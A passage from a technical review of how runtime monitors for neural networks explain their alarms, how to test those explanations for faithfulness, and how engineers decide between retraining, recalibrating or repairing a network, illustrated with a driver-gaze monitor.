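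In another example, the network mistook a horse for a collie. The monitor raised an alarm, and the scores were far from the collie profile. Choi and colleagues count this as a detection error because the network had been trained to recognize horses. By the definition of Guérin and colleagues, though, the alarm was correct because the network was wrong. The horse was also unusual compared with the horse profile, so Choi and colleagues suggest adding more varied horses to the training data, such as ones with black and white hair.

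The concept names are the weakest part of the method. The learning process produces numbered directions, and a person looks at the patches that score highest on direction 90 and names it "dolphin-like skin". Someone else might call it "smooth grey surface". Aiming for more separability makes naming harder, because the patches for a concept then resemble each other less. Choi and colleagues did not test the explanations on users and argue that such a study would be difficult to design.

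### Named features as the monitor's inputs

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person's judgement with a fixed test. Its monitor, MIND, tracks networks that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's values from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

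The researchers fix the possible names in advance, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the named fact is true almost every time the feature is active, and if the feature is active in a large enough share of the cases where the fact is true. The name must then pass the same test on recordings that were not used to choose it.

When a feature's name describes a decision, Ahmed and colleagues also force the feature to a high value and watch what the robot does. In one network, they tried this for 14 kinds of movement, and for 12 of them the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. This shows that the feature can steer the arm, which is much stronger evidence for its name than a set of similar-looking patches.

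MIND's alarm score is a weighted sum of simple statistics about the named features, such as how often each was active recently and how often it switched on and off. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per statistic. If "gripper near the bowl" has a weight of −2 and an average value of 0.8, and its value is now 0, it contributes −2 × (0 − 0.8) = 1.6. If "gripper closing next" has a weight of 1.5 and has risen from an average of 0.2 to 0.8, it contributes 0.9. Together they raise the score by 2.5, and nearly two thirds of that comes from the gripper not being near the bowl.

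Someone watching a gripper close short of a bowl can't tell whether the cause was the network's wrong estimate of the bowl's position or an early decision to close. MIND reports an early decision when the concept "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near the bowl" is not.

Because the concepts are the monitor's own inputs, no information is lost by converting other values into concepts. Ahmed and colleagues also found that using named features did not reduce accuracy. On one robot network, they gave an AUROC of 0.991 and half as many false alarms as using all the layer's values, which gave 0.988. But MIND is trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones, and it needs a record of when each named fact was true. A carmaker would have to label glare and eyelids frame by frame, and the monitor could not name a cause that was missing from the list.

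### Decision trees that stand in for a controller

A monitor can also check what the system does against rules that people can read. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, built "reasonableness monitors" that check the separate parts of a self-driving car and explain their verdicts. When the parts disagree, another program combines the explanations into a tree of arguments that a person can question.

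If nobody has written the rules, engineers can try to extract them from a learned controller. *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* (Lukina, 2023) proposes using decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree that imitates a learned braking controller might check whether the gap to the car ahead is under 20 metres, then whether it is closing at more than 5 metres per second, and brake if both are true.

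A monitor built on this tree would compare the tree's action with the controller's. If the controller failed to brake with a gap of 15 metres closing at 8 metres per second, the monitor would raise an alarm, and the two answers would explain it. Engineers can also read the whole tree before the car is on the road, and Lukina reports that such trees have revealed safety weaknesses in learned controllers.

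The explanation is faithful to the monitor, because the monitor is the tree, but it may be less faithful to the controller, which the tree only imitates. If the two agreed on 98% of decisions and the controller made ten decisions a second, they would disagree once every five seconds on average, usually without any danger. Lukina suggests that a monitor should keep only the knowledge that matters for a stated safety requirement, which should remove many of the resulting alarms. Lukina notes that most research on decision trees still aims for ordinary accuracy instead of formal safety. The proposal includes no experiments, so it is unclear how large a tree a real driving controller would need.

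### Proofs that the system broke a rule

Metric temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. Most monitors for such rules output only yes or no. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, 2023) presents Explanator2, a monitor that returns a proof tree with every verdict.

Suppose a car must brake within two seconds of a warning. In the notation of the logic, the rule is

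warning → ◇[0,2] brake

where the arrow means "if … then" and ◇[0,2] means "at some moment between 0 and 2 seconds from now". The car's log has one entry per second:

| Time in seconds | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | warning | none | none | brake |

The rule is false at second 10, and the proof works up from the log:

1. The entry for second 10 contains "warning", so the "if" part is true.
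2. The entries for seconds 10, 11 and 12 do not contain "brake".
3. These are all the entries from 0 to 2 seconds after the warning, so "brake within two seconds" is false.
4. The "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, so the car broke the rule.

The proof is exact because each step applies the definition of one symbol in the rule, and each starting point is an entry that anyone can look up. Lima and colleagues proved that their system yields a proof of violation exactly when the log violates the rule, and they checked this result with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They also built and verified a separate checker that can test every proof the monitor produces, but they did not verify the program that searches for the proofs.

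The same violation can have several valid proofs, and Explanator2 returns one of the smallest. This keeps explanations short but can hide part of the problem. Suppose the rule also required the hazard lights to come on at the same moment as the brakes, and neither did. The brakes' failure to come on is enough to prove the violation, so a smallest proof might not mention the lights. An engineer who fixed only the brakes would get the same alarm again.

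Rules about the future also delay the verdict. At second 12, another entry for that second could still arrive, so the monitor reports the violation only when it receives the entry for second 13. That is fine for an engineer reading the log but too late to help the driver. Computing the proofs adds little further delay. In tests with 100,000 events, Explanator2 was about as fast as most yes-or-no monitors on rules about the past and slightly slower on rules that included the future. It used more memory, because a proof can contain the whole log.

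An exact proof covers only what the rule mentions and what the log contains. Suppose the driver is looking at his lap but the gaze network classifies his gaze as "road". No warning sounds, so the "if" part of the rule is false, and the monitor correctly proves that the car obeyed the rule. Lukina calls this problem inherent because a monitor may not recognize anything beyond its specification. She argues that the monitor should be able to adapt if people inspect a failure and the specification then changes. Even a proof of a violation does not show why the car failed to brake.

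### Reasons written by a language model

Vision-language models take in images and text and write text, so they can describe failures that nobody has listed. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, a vision-language model trained to watch videos of robots, decide whether the task failed and explain why. One output gives the verdict and another gives the reason, and the model revises both over several rounds. It learned from many videos labelled only "success" or "failure" and a smaller number with written explanations.

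Qi and colleagues measured the verdict and the reason separately. Another language model scored each reason from 0 to 1 by comparing its meaning with a reference explanation, so the scores do not show what share of the reasons were correct.

| Test videos | Correct verdicts | Score of the written reason |
|---|---|---|
| RLBench (simulated) | 91.7% | 0.72 |
| ManiSkill (simulated) | 99.0% | 0.67 |
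| Sparrow (real warehouse) | 73.3% | 0.50 |
| ARMBench (real warehouse) | 72.5% | 0.70 |

A method can give correct verdicts without giving equally good reasons. Its verdicts are by far the most accurate on ManiSkill, but its reasons are not the best there. On RLBench, a simpler version without the revision rounds and the training for them gave 89.7% correct verdicts, but its reasons scored only 0.46. The full method greatly improved the reasons but barely improved the verdicts.

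In one example, the model correctly reported a failure but gave a wrong reason. It first changed the reason to agree with the verdict and only later made it accurate. Qi and colleagues observe that revisions generally change the reason to fit the verdict, because the verdict is more reliable. This probably makes the final text more accurate, but it also means a reason can agree with a verdict without having led to it.

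In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model to check a robot's plans as well as its movements. When they combined it with a robot controller, the robot completed more tasks in simulation and in the real world. The model learned to reason step by step from explanations written by another vision-language model. This kind of training teaches a model what a good explanation looks like, but does not directly train it to describe its own computation.

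These models are also slow. ARMOR's underlying model took about 8 seconds per question on eight data-centre processors, and three rounds of revision raised this to 11 seconds. A driver has only a second or two to react. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a robot network's internal values and runs 5 to 20,000 times faster than a separate large model. A carmaker might therefore let a fast monitor raise the alarm and have a language model write the reason afterwards, but the language model would then be explaining a decision it took no part in.

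### Whether the reason produced the verdict

A fluent reason may have little to do with how a model reached its verdict, even when the same model gives both. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested this with two simulated robot arms, one turning a key while the other pushed a door. They knew the cause of every failure because they had recorded the forces and movements. They gave a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, two images of each attempt and asked whether a particular hand had acted too late.

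A linear formula fitted to the model's internal values almost perfectly separated late attempts from attempts where the push was too weak, with an AUROC above 0.98 for either hand. The model therefore contained the information, but its answers generally did not reflect it. Their median AUROC was 0.50 for the hand with the key and 0.60 for the hand pushing the door. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Of three wordings for the hand with the key, one gave 0.98 and another 0.47.

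Showing the model a successful attempt beforehand raised the medians to 0.97 and 0.79. Bonin and colleagues then removed from the model's internal values the direction that their formula used. The answers barely changed, so even the correct ones apparently did not depend on that direction. The model is small and answered only yes or no, so larger models writing full explanations may behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests an easy check: an engineer can word the request for a reason in several ways and distrust the reason if it changes.

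Some causes can't be identified from a recording. In 119 of the 386 attempts where the door stayed shut despite correct gestures, the push was both badly timed and too weak. When the hand with the key was late, no sensor on the robot could reveal that the push was also too weak. Always diagnosing a single cause led to 211 repairs within two tries. Correcting both causes if the first correction failed led to 297, the same number as when the true cause was known. Written reasons should therefore include "cause unknown" as an option, though a model trained to always supply a cause may seldom use it.

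Another way to check a reason is to change the evidence it cites. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) did this with six vision-language models in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. They asked the models about 300 pictures, 80 of them driving scenes, and edited the details that each model gave as its reasons. When they replaced the racket strings that one model had cited with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, where 1 would mean that the answer and explanation fitted every edited picture. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, so current ones may do better. Failing the test is good evidence against a reason, but Ding and colleagues stress that passing it doesn't prove the reason caused the answer.

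Readers also can't judge whether a written reason is accurate by checking whether the verdict is correct. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) shows that vision-language models can reach correct answers from descriptions of things that are not in the picture, and wrong answers from accurate descriptions.

MIND avoids part of this problem by giving the language model a record of the named features behind the alarm and asking it to put that record into words. The resulting sentence can still mislead if the language model misreports the record or if the record points to the wrong cause. For the gaze monitor, a fixed template such as "glare: 2.9, highest normal value: 2.1" would always match the record. If the carmaker prefers fluent sentences, it can store the numbers beside them so the engineer can compare them.

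## Testing whether explanations are accurate and help engineers find faults

Suppose a heatmap attributes the alarm about the driver in tinted glasses to the reflection on his left lens. Before the engineer orders new training images, she should check that the reflection raised the monitor's score. She also needs evidence that such explanations lead engineers to real faults, because an accurate explanation can still be useless to its reader.

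The distance score and the proof trees repeat the monitor's own calculation, so they need little checking for accuracy, but heatmaps, learned concepts and written reasons need much more. Detection completeness, covered in the previous section, measures how well a whole set of concepts preserves a monitor's performance, but not whether the explanation of one alarm is accurate.

### Altering the named feature

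In a removal test, an engineer alters the feature named in the explanation, runs the monitor again and checks whether the alarm clears. The engineer should also alter a random feature of the same size for comparison, because almost any edit will clear some alarms.

Suppose an engineer tests 100 alarms. Altering the feature named in the explanation clears 72 of them, and altering a random feature clears 30. The explanations therefore identify relevant features better than chance, but in the 28 cases where the alarm stayed on, the named feature was at most part of the cause. Some of the 72 might also have cleared after a random change. If all 30 alarms that did so are among the 72, only 42 depended on the named feature in particular. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, the number is 70. She can find the actual number by recording both results for each alarm instead of only the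 totals.

Counting cleared alarms also hides how far the score moved. If the threshold is 1, almost any edit will bring a score of 1.02 below it. A fall from 5 to 1.5 is much stronger evidence, even though the alarm stays on.

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, measured such falls on a monitor that listens to an industrial wood planer. The monitor is an autoencoder trained on recordings of normal operation, and its score is the reconstruction error. The researchers replaced the highlighted parts of an abnormal recording with the autoencoder's own reconstruction, which approximates normal sound. They then calculated

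faithfulness = 1 − (error after replacement / error before)

and counted negative results as zero. If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.20, faithfulness is 0.6.

One study compared six kinds of explanation on two autoencoders, one trained in the usual way and one trained to fill in hidden patches. The second detected faults slightly less well, with an average AUROC of 0.864 against 0.885, but its explanations were more faithful with every method. A map of the reconstruction error was the most faithful explanation, as expected, because the monitor's score is the average of that map.

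A different method, the saliency map, best matched the moments that experts had marked as abnormal, so an expert's approval is a poor substitute for a removal test. One version of the removal test replaced only segments that overlapped the experts' marks, so it could not expose a monitor that was reacting to something the experts considered normal.

### When the edit itself looks strange

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that masking pixels to remove a feature can add sharp artefacts that push an image outside the normal data. A classifier's confidence may then fall because the image is unusual, even if the masked pixels didn't matter, which makes the explanation look more accurate than it is.

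With a monitor, the distortion can also make a correct explanation fail the test. Monitors flag strange images, so a grey patch over the reflection may keep the alarm on even if the reflection caused it. The random edit is only a partial safeguard, because the monitor may react more strongly to a patch over an eye than to one over a cheek.

It helps to replace the feature with something ordinary, as Elrashid and colleagues did. For the gaze monitor, it may be best to make the change physically, by photographing a test driver with and without the glasses, in the same seat and light.

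Another approach, remove-and-retrain, tests a model that has been trained on masked images, so they are not unfamiliar to it. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, researchers mask the highest-ranked pixels throughout the data, train a new model on the masked images and measure its accuracy. They compare this with the accuracy after masking the same share of pixels at random. If the explanation is good, masking its highest-ranked pixels should reduce accuracy much more than random masking does.

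Each measurement requires a full training run, and the test examines the resulting model instead of the one in the car. Experiments in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) suggest that a later version of the test, designed to remove bias, is still sensitive to heatmap processing that doesn't depend on the model. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that popular measures of this kind give inconsistent results across models, datasets and even stages of training. Small differences between explanation methods therefore mean little, though a gap as large as 72 to 30 is harder to dismiss.

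### Removing a feature or keeping only that feature

A removal test measures whether the score falls without the named feature. Another common test measures whether the score stays high with only that feature. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

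Suppose glare, dark lenses and a turned head all contribute to the gaze monitor's score. Glare and dark lenses both hide the eyes, so when one is present, adding the other changes the score little.

| Features left in the image | Score |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| All except glare | 0.8 |
| All except the turned head | 0.6 |
| Glare only | 0.5 |
| Turned head only | 0.2 |

Two tests of the same explanations can give opposite results. One explanation attributes the alarm to glare and another attributes it to the turned head. Removing the glare lowers the score by 0.1 and removing the turned head lowers it by 0.3, so the turned-head explanation does better on the removal test. But glare alone gives a score of 0.5 and the turned head alone gives 0.2, so the glare explanation does better when each feature is tested alone.

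Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between the two tests should depend on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. Removal is the better test if the engineer wants to know which single change would do most to quiet this alarm. If she wants to know whether glare could set off alarms for other drivers, she should keep only the glare.

### Scrambling the weights

The randomisation test replaces some or all of the network's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates this with the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. A gradient-based explanation of this function consists of the two weights, so it must change when they do. For a deep network, the test randomises either the layers one after another, starting from the output, or only one layer.

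If the explanation stays the same after layers are scrambled, it can't depend on what those layers had learned. When Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 2020, the heatmap methods that failed included Guided Backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass backward through the network, and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. An engineer who explains alarms with such a method should test the exact variant she uses. She should also scramble the monitor's own numbers, such as its cluster centres, since they help produce the alarm.

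The result of a sanity check can depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. An explanation of a model must still depend on the model, but passing the check is weak evidence that the explanation is accurate, because it can change with the weights and be wrong every time.

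### Small changes to the input

A stability test changes the image slightly and checks whether the explanation stays the same. Video from a gaze camera already contains such pairs of images, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the monitor's score is 2.0 in both frames but the explanation moves from the reflection to the steering wheel, the engineer has good reason to doubt the explanation.

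Sometimes the instability comes from the monitor itself. With the distance score, if two dimensions deviate by 1.99 and 2.00 radii, a tiny change in the image can switch which one deviates more, and the dimension named in a faithful explanation will then change too. This is another reason to log every dimension above the threshold.

A stable explanation can be wrong. A program that gave "glare" as the explanation for every alarm would be stable, but it would fail a removal test whenever something else caused the alarm.

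### Explanations when the data drift

Results from tests done before release may not hold a year later, after drivers, seasons and cameras have changed. Ozechi studied this problem in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using records of card payments, some fraudulent. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random values of random features until each record is separated from the rest. Unusual records usually need fewer splits.

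The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a record through these splits and scores the feature used at each one. The score is the number of training records before the split divided by the number that remain with the record afterwards. A feature scores 100 if its split leaves 10 of 1,000 training records, but only 2 if it leaves 500.

Ozechi trained one forest on the earliest 60% of the payments, left it unchanged and tested it on four later periods of 59,054 payments each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly, but the relation between the features and fraud had not detectably changed. Ozechi trained four more forests, each on one of the later periods.

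The removal test replaced the five highest-ranked features with their median values from the original training data. In the unchanged forest, this changed the anomaly score by 3.49% in the first period and 3.17% in the last, a relative decline of 9.1%. In the other four forests, the effect declined by 3.5% to 10.7%. Altering the highest-ranked feature had about 24 times the effect of altering a random one.

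Drift away from the training data may not fully explain the decline. The forest trained on the last period also had its lowest result on that period, its own training data, and its highest on the first, so the scores of later payments may have responded less to this kind of edit. The measure also counts a change in either direction, so an edit that makes a payment look more suspicious counts in the explanation's favour. The named features did far better than random ones, but editing five of them moved the score by only about 3%, because the explanations spread the attribution over some 200 features.

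Ozechi also tested whether old explanations fit new models. Ozechi used the unchanged forest's explanations to choose which features to alter in newer forests, which were retrained on all the data up to each period. Altering these features had 72% to 77% of the effect of altering those chosen using the newer forests' own explanations, and the gap did not widen over time. Old explanations therefore remain useful clues, but the carmaker should generate new ones after each update.

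Detection got worse over the same months. The unchanged forest's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Anyone tracking detection performance would have noticed a problem, so the study doesn't show explanations failing while detection holds steady. It covers one dataset and one kind of detector.

### Whether people find planted faults

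Testing only for accuracy can favour vague explanations. *AnomalyJev* (2026) scored 11,586 written explanations of images for accuracy and completeness. A model that fills in templates ranked first for accuracy, largely because its sentences contained few details that could be wrong. An explanation such as "an anomaly at the left of the image" may be accurate, but it gives an engineer little to act on.

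A more direct test is to plant a fault and see whether people find it. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network separated sky from bamboo 97% of the time when given only backgrounds, so it had clearly learned to use the background as a shortcut. The heatmaps revealed this, as their similarity to a reference map of the background ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical.

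The heatmaps were much less help with wrong labels. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the training pictures and compared the heatmaps of those pictures with heatmaps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, so the heatmaps gave little sign of which labels were wrong.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling networks that recognize dog breeds. The participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network. With two of the three kinds of heatmap, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third kind, both networks had a median of 3. Most participants noticed that the second network's heatmaps highlighted unexpected places, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected other faulty networks more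 firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. This reliance on wrong predictions is worrying because a network that uses a shortcut can give correct answers throughout testing, so only the explanation would reveal the fault.

In that study, the researchers knew which shortcut to look for in the heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted three signals in training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to an image switched its answer to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

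The study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. One group was warned about possible false signals. The explanations were heatmaps, concept scores or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale of 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
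|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the faulty network's rating from 4 to 3. This helps a little, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and few companies would withdraw a product over it. The influential images also lowered the sound network's rating, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the networks apart. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty network. Somebody has to choose TCAV's concepts in advance, so an engineer who has never thought of glare won't test for it.

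Heatmaps could also wrongly suggest a fault in a sound network. When an image contained the hospital tag, the similarity between the heatmap and an ideal map of the tag alone was 0.47 to 0.88 for faulty networks and 0.41 to 0.81 for sound ones. A bright patch over the reflection is therefore weak evidence that the gaze network relies on it. Guided Backpropagation matched the tag best in faulty networks, although it had failed the randomisation test in 2020, so finding a known fault doesn't prove that a method describes the model. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur, which is a concern for a camera whose lens may fog.

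Later work is somewhat more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) shows that concepts can expose irrelevant cues, such as the water in pictures of ships. These results concern the information in the explanations, but participants in the 2020 study often saw the evidence without acting on it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) involved people, but only in six sessions where computer science students marked the concepts they considered irrelevant.

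All these experiments tested explanations of predictions, not alarms. A carmaker could adapt the design to alarms by building one monitor with a planted fault, such as a strong reaction to one camera's noise, and one without it. Engineers who don't know about the fault would examine both monitors, and only half of the engineers would see explanations.

### What engineers say they lack

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which engineers used explanations mainly for debugging, and data scientists often trusted these explanations too much.

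Some engineers can't run all the tests above. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who work on critical systems, mainly in cars and telecommunications. Four described the network as a black box whose inner states they could not see, and one said that a supplier would not disclose the details. An engineer without the weights can't scramble them or compute most heatmaps, but she can still run a removal test if the supplier lets her feed in altered images and read the score. A carmaker should ask for at least that access in the contract.

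Five interviewees had trouble deciding what a monitor should measure and where to set its limits. One agreed that confidence was important but asked, "what can actually go wrong here?" Others mentioned the limited computing power in cars, safety standards that offer little guidance on machine learning, and monitors that reject correct detections.

Even a faithful explanation of an alarm may not identify its cause. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Most teams could easily see that their data had shifted but struggled to tell a fault from a harmless change. One participant said of the measurements that "they naturally go up or down."

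In five of the seven groups, people had no systematic map of how data flowed through their system, so they traced faults by hand. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the intake of source data. The teams recorded software versions and settings but had not linked these records to the alarms. For the gaze monitor, an explanation might correctly state that images had become brighter without showing that the cause was a camera update the night before. Storing the camera's software version with every alarm would make that cause much easier to find.

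*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that the most common difficulty was locating the root cause, which 31 sources reported. Only eight reported trouble interpreting a monitor's output or acting on it, and 30 offered some help with that problem. Tools that explain alarms seem more common than tools that trace a fault across data, model and infrastructure.

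There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live use. Most of the unevaluated claims came from the websites of monitoring tools. A carmaker that buys such a tool will probably have to test it itself.

### An acceptance checklist

Before the engineer changes anything because of an explanation, she should be able to confirm the following:

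1. Altering the named feature clears far more alarms, or lowers the score far more, than altering a random feature of equal size. The altered images look like ones the camera could have taken.
2. The explanation changes when she or the supplier scrambles the weights of the network and the numbers in the monitor.
3. The explanation stays much the same across neighbouring frames in which the score barely changes.
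4. Engineers who don't know about a planted fault find it more often with the explanation than without it, and don't report the same fault in a sound system.
5. The explanation comes from the current versions of the network and monitor, and the log records those versions along with the camera's software and settings.
6. Someone repeats the removal test on recent alarms after every update and whenever the incoming data drift.

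## Deciding whether to retrain, repair or leave the network alone

An explanation that passes these checks still covers only one alarm. The engineer may have several hundred alarms from the past week and must make one decision about the gaze network. She needs to know what caused most of them, whether that cause made the network wrong more often, and what each remedy would cost.

### Five causes and their remedies

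Retraining fits the network again on new or extended data. It is the best-known remedy, but it is the wrong response to several common causes of alarms, and most of the alternatives cost less. The engineer can instead fix the source of the data or reset the monitor's threshold. She can recalibrate the network, which adjusts its stated probabilities without changing how it ranks cases, or repair it by changing selected weights to remove one known fault. She can also roll back to an earlier version, or restrict where the system is used until a better version is ready.

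| Cause | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor or data pipeline | Alarms start suddenly and come from one type of camera or one software version | Fix the source, and roll back any network retrained on the faulty data |
| Harmless change in the inputs | More alarms, but the network is right as often as before | Leave the network alone and reset the threshold |
| New kind of input | Errors concentrate in images that share something the training data lacked | Restrict use, then retrain, or repair if the fault is narrow |
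| Changed relation between inputs and answers | More errors on images that look ordinary, often without an alarm | Retrain on newly labelled data, or recalibrate if only the probabilities are off |
| Badly set monitor | Too many false alarms or missed errors from the first day | Reset the threshold |

Alarms alone can't separate these causes, so the engineer also needs correct answers for some recent images. She could have people label a random sample that includes images without an alarm. If the network is right as often as it was at release, the inputs have probably changed harmlessly or someone set the monitor badly. Even large changes can be harmless. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) screened 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of the 428 features had shifted significantly between the two halves of the data, but the fraud model did not consistently get worse.

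Images that raise no alarm matter most when the relation between inputs and answers has changed. Suppose a new version of the car has its instruments on a low central screen. A driver reading them looks in the direction that used to be labelled "lap", but the correct answer is now "instruments". His image resembles the training images, so a monitor that measures familiarity is unlikely to raise an alarm.

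Resetting a threshold takes care. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that choose among written options and give each a probability. They set thresholds so that the answers above them would reach a target accuracy. Thresholds that only just met the target on the calibration data missed it in 147 of 190 evaluations, even though the new data were of the same kind. Thresholds set with a statistical safety margin met it in all 190. Changing the language also caused failures. A threshold set on English text for 95% accuracy reached that level in only 8 of 51 language settings.

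The same study compared remedies under drift. Where the change did not harm the model, an automatic retraining loop avoided needless retraining but cost about the same as recalibration alone. Where the change did harm the model, rechecking the threshold every period met the guarantee more often, although that finding came from an exploratory analysis. For the gaze monitor, a stricter threshold would be a temporary measure. It would keep the accepted answers reliable, but it would not improve the network and would switch off the attention warnings more often.

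*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tests a rule that does nothing when drift is small, recalibrates when drift is moderate and the probabilities have become inaccurate, and retrains only when drift is severe. On 1.35 million loans, the rule cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, but the model was modestly worse at ranking borrowers by risk. Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds using the same nine years of data on which they judged the rule, so the saving would probably be smaller on new data.

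*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) suggests fitting a small second model to recent data to tell a pipeline fault from a real change. If both the new model and the deployed one do badly, the fault may lie in the features, labels or pipeline. If the new model does much better, the world has probably changed. A lasting sensor fault could make this test misleading, though. If one camera makes every image too bright by the same amount, a model trained on those images can learn to adjust for it and will do better, although nothing outside the camera has changed.

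### What changed in the data

A drift test may show that this month's images differ from the training images, but the engineer also needs to know how they differ. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes the difference as a map that moves the old data onto the new. The most accurate map might change every feature of every image by a different amount, which nobody could read, so the method allows only simpler maps. A "k-sparse" map can change only k features. With k = 1, it might be "add 30 to the brightness". A "k-cluster" map divides the data into k groups and moves everything in a group by the same amount, so it could show that images of drivers with glasses became brighter while the others stayed the same. The user chooses k, and a larger k describes the change more accurately but makes the map harder to read.

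Such a map describes a change but not its cause. Suppose the height of the sun affects the camera's exposure setting, and both affect the brightness of the image. In winter the sun is lower, so all three quantities change, and a feature-by-feature comparison would flag all three even though the camera still responds to the sun as it always did.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, therefore compare causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes, such as the exposure setting for a given height of the sun. They measure each mechanism's change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a new distribution *P* and an old distribution *Q* is

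*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. The divergences of the separate mechanisms add up to the divergence of all the variables together, so each mechanism has an exact share of the total. If low sun rises from 10% of images to 30% and nothing else changes, the sun's share is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9), or about 0.15, and the other two shares are zero. If a software update had instead changed how the camera sets its exposure, the exposure mechanism would have the positive share, and the engineer would look at the update before changing the network.

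If she cares about only one quantity, such as average brightness, the shares no longer add up so simply, because the effect of changing one mechanism depends on which others have already changed. As *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) explains, the method therefore gives each mechanism its Shapley value, which is its effect averaged over all orders in which the mechanisms could be changed. Choi and colleagues used the same kind of average to rank concepts. A share can be negative if one change partly cancels another.

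The engineer has to supply the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and this may be the biggest obstacle in practice. Most of the focus groups described in the previous section lacked even a map of how data flowed through their system.

### Which change caused the errors

The size of a change in the data is not a reliable guide to how much harm it does. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of causal graph but divides up the drop in the model's performance instead of the change in the data.

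Suppose that the gaze network's error rate rises from 5.6% in summer to 14.8% in winter, and that two things have changed. Low sun now appears in 30% of images instead of 10%, and many of the camera's lens covers have become scratched. The scratches raise the error rate in low sun from 20% to 40% but leave it at 4% in other light. The method starts by finding the error rate for every combination of old and new conditions:

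| Share of low sun | Lens covers | Error rate | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Summer | 5.6% | 0 |
| Winter | Summer | 8.8% | 3.2 |
| Summer | Winter | 7.6% | 2.0 |
| Winter | Winter | 14.8% | 9.2 |

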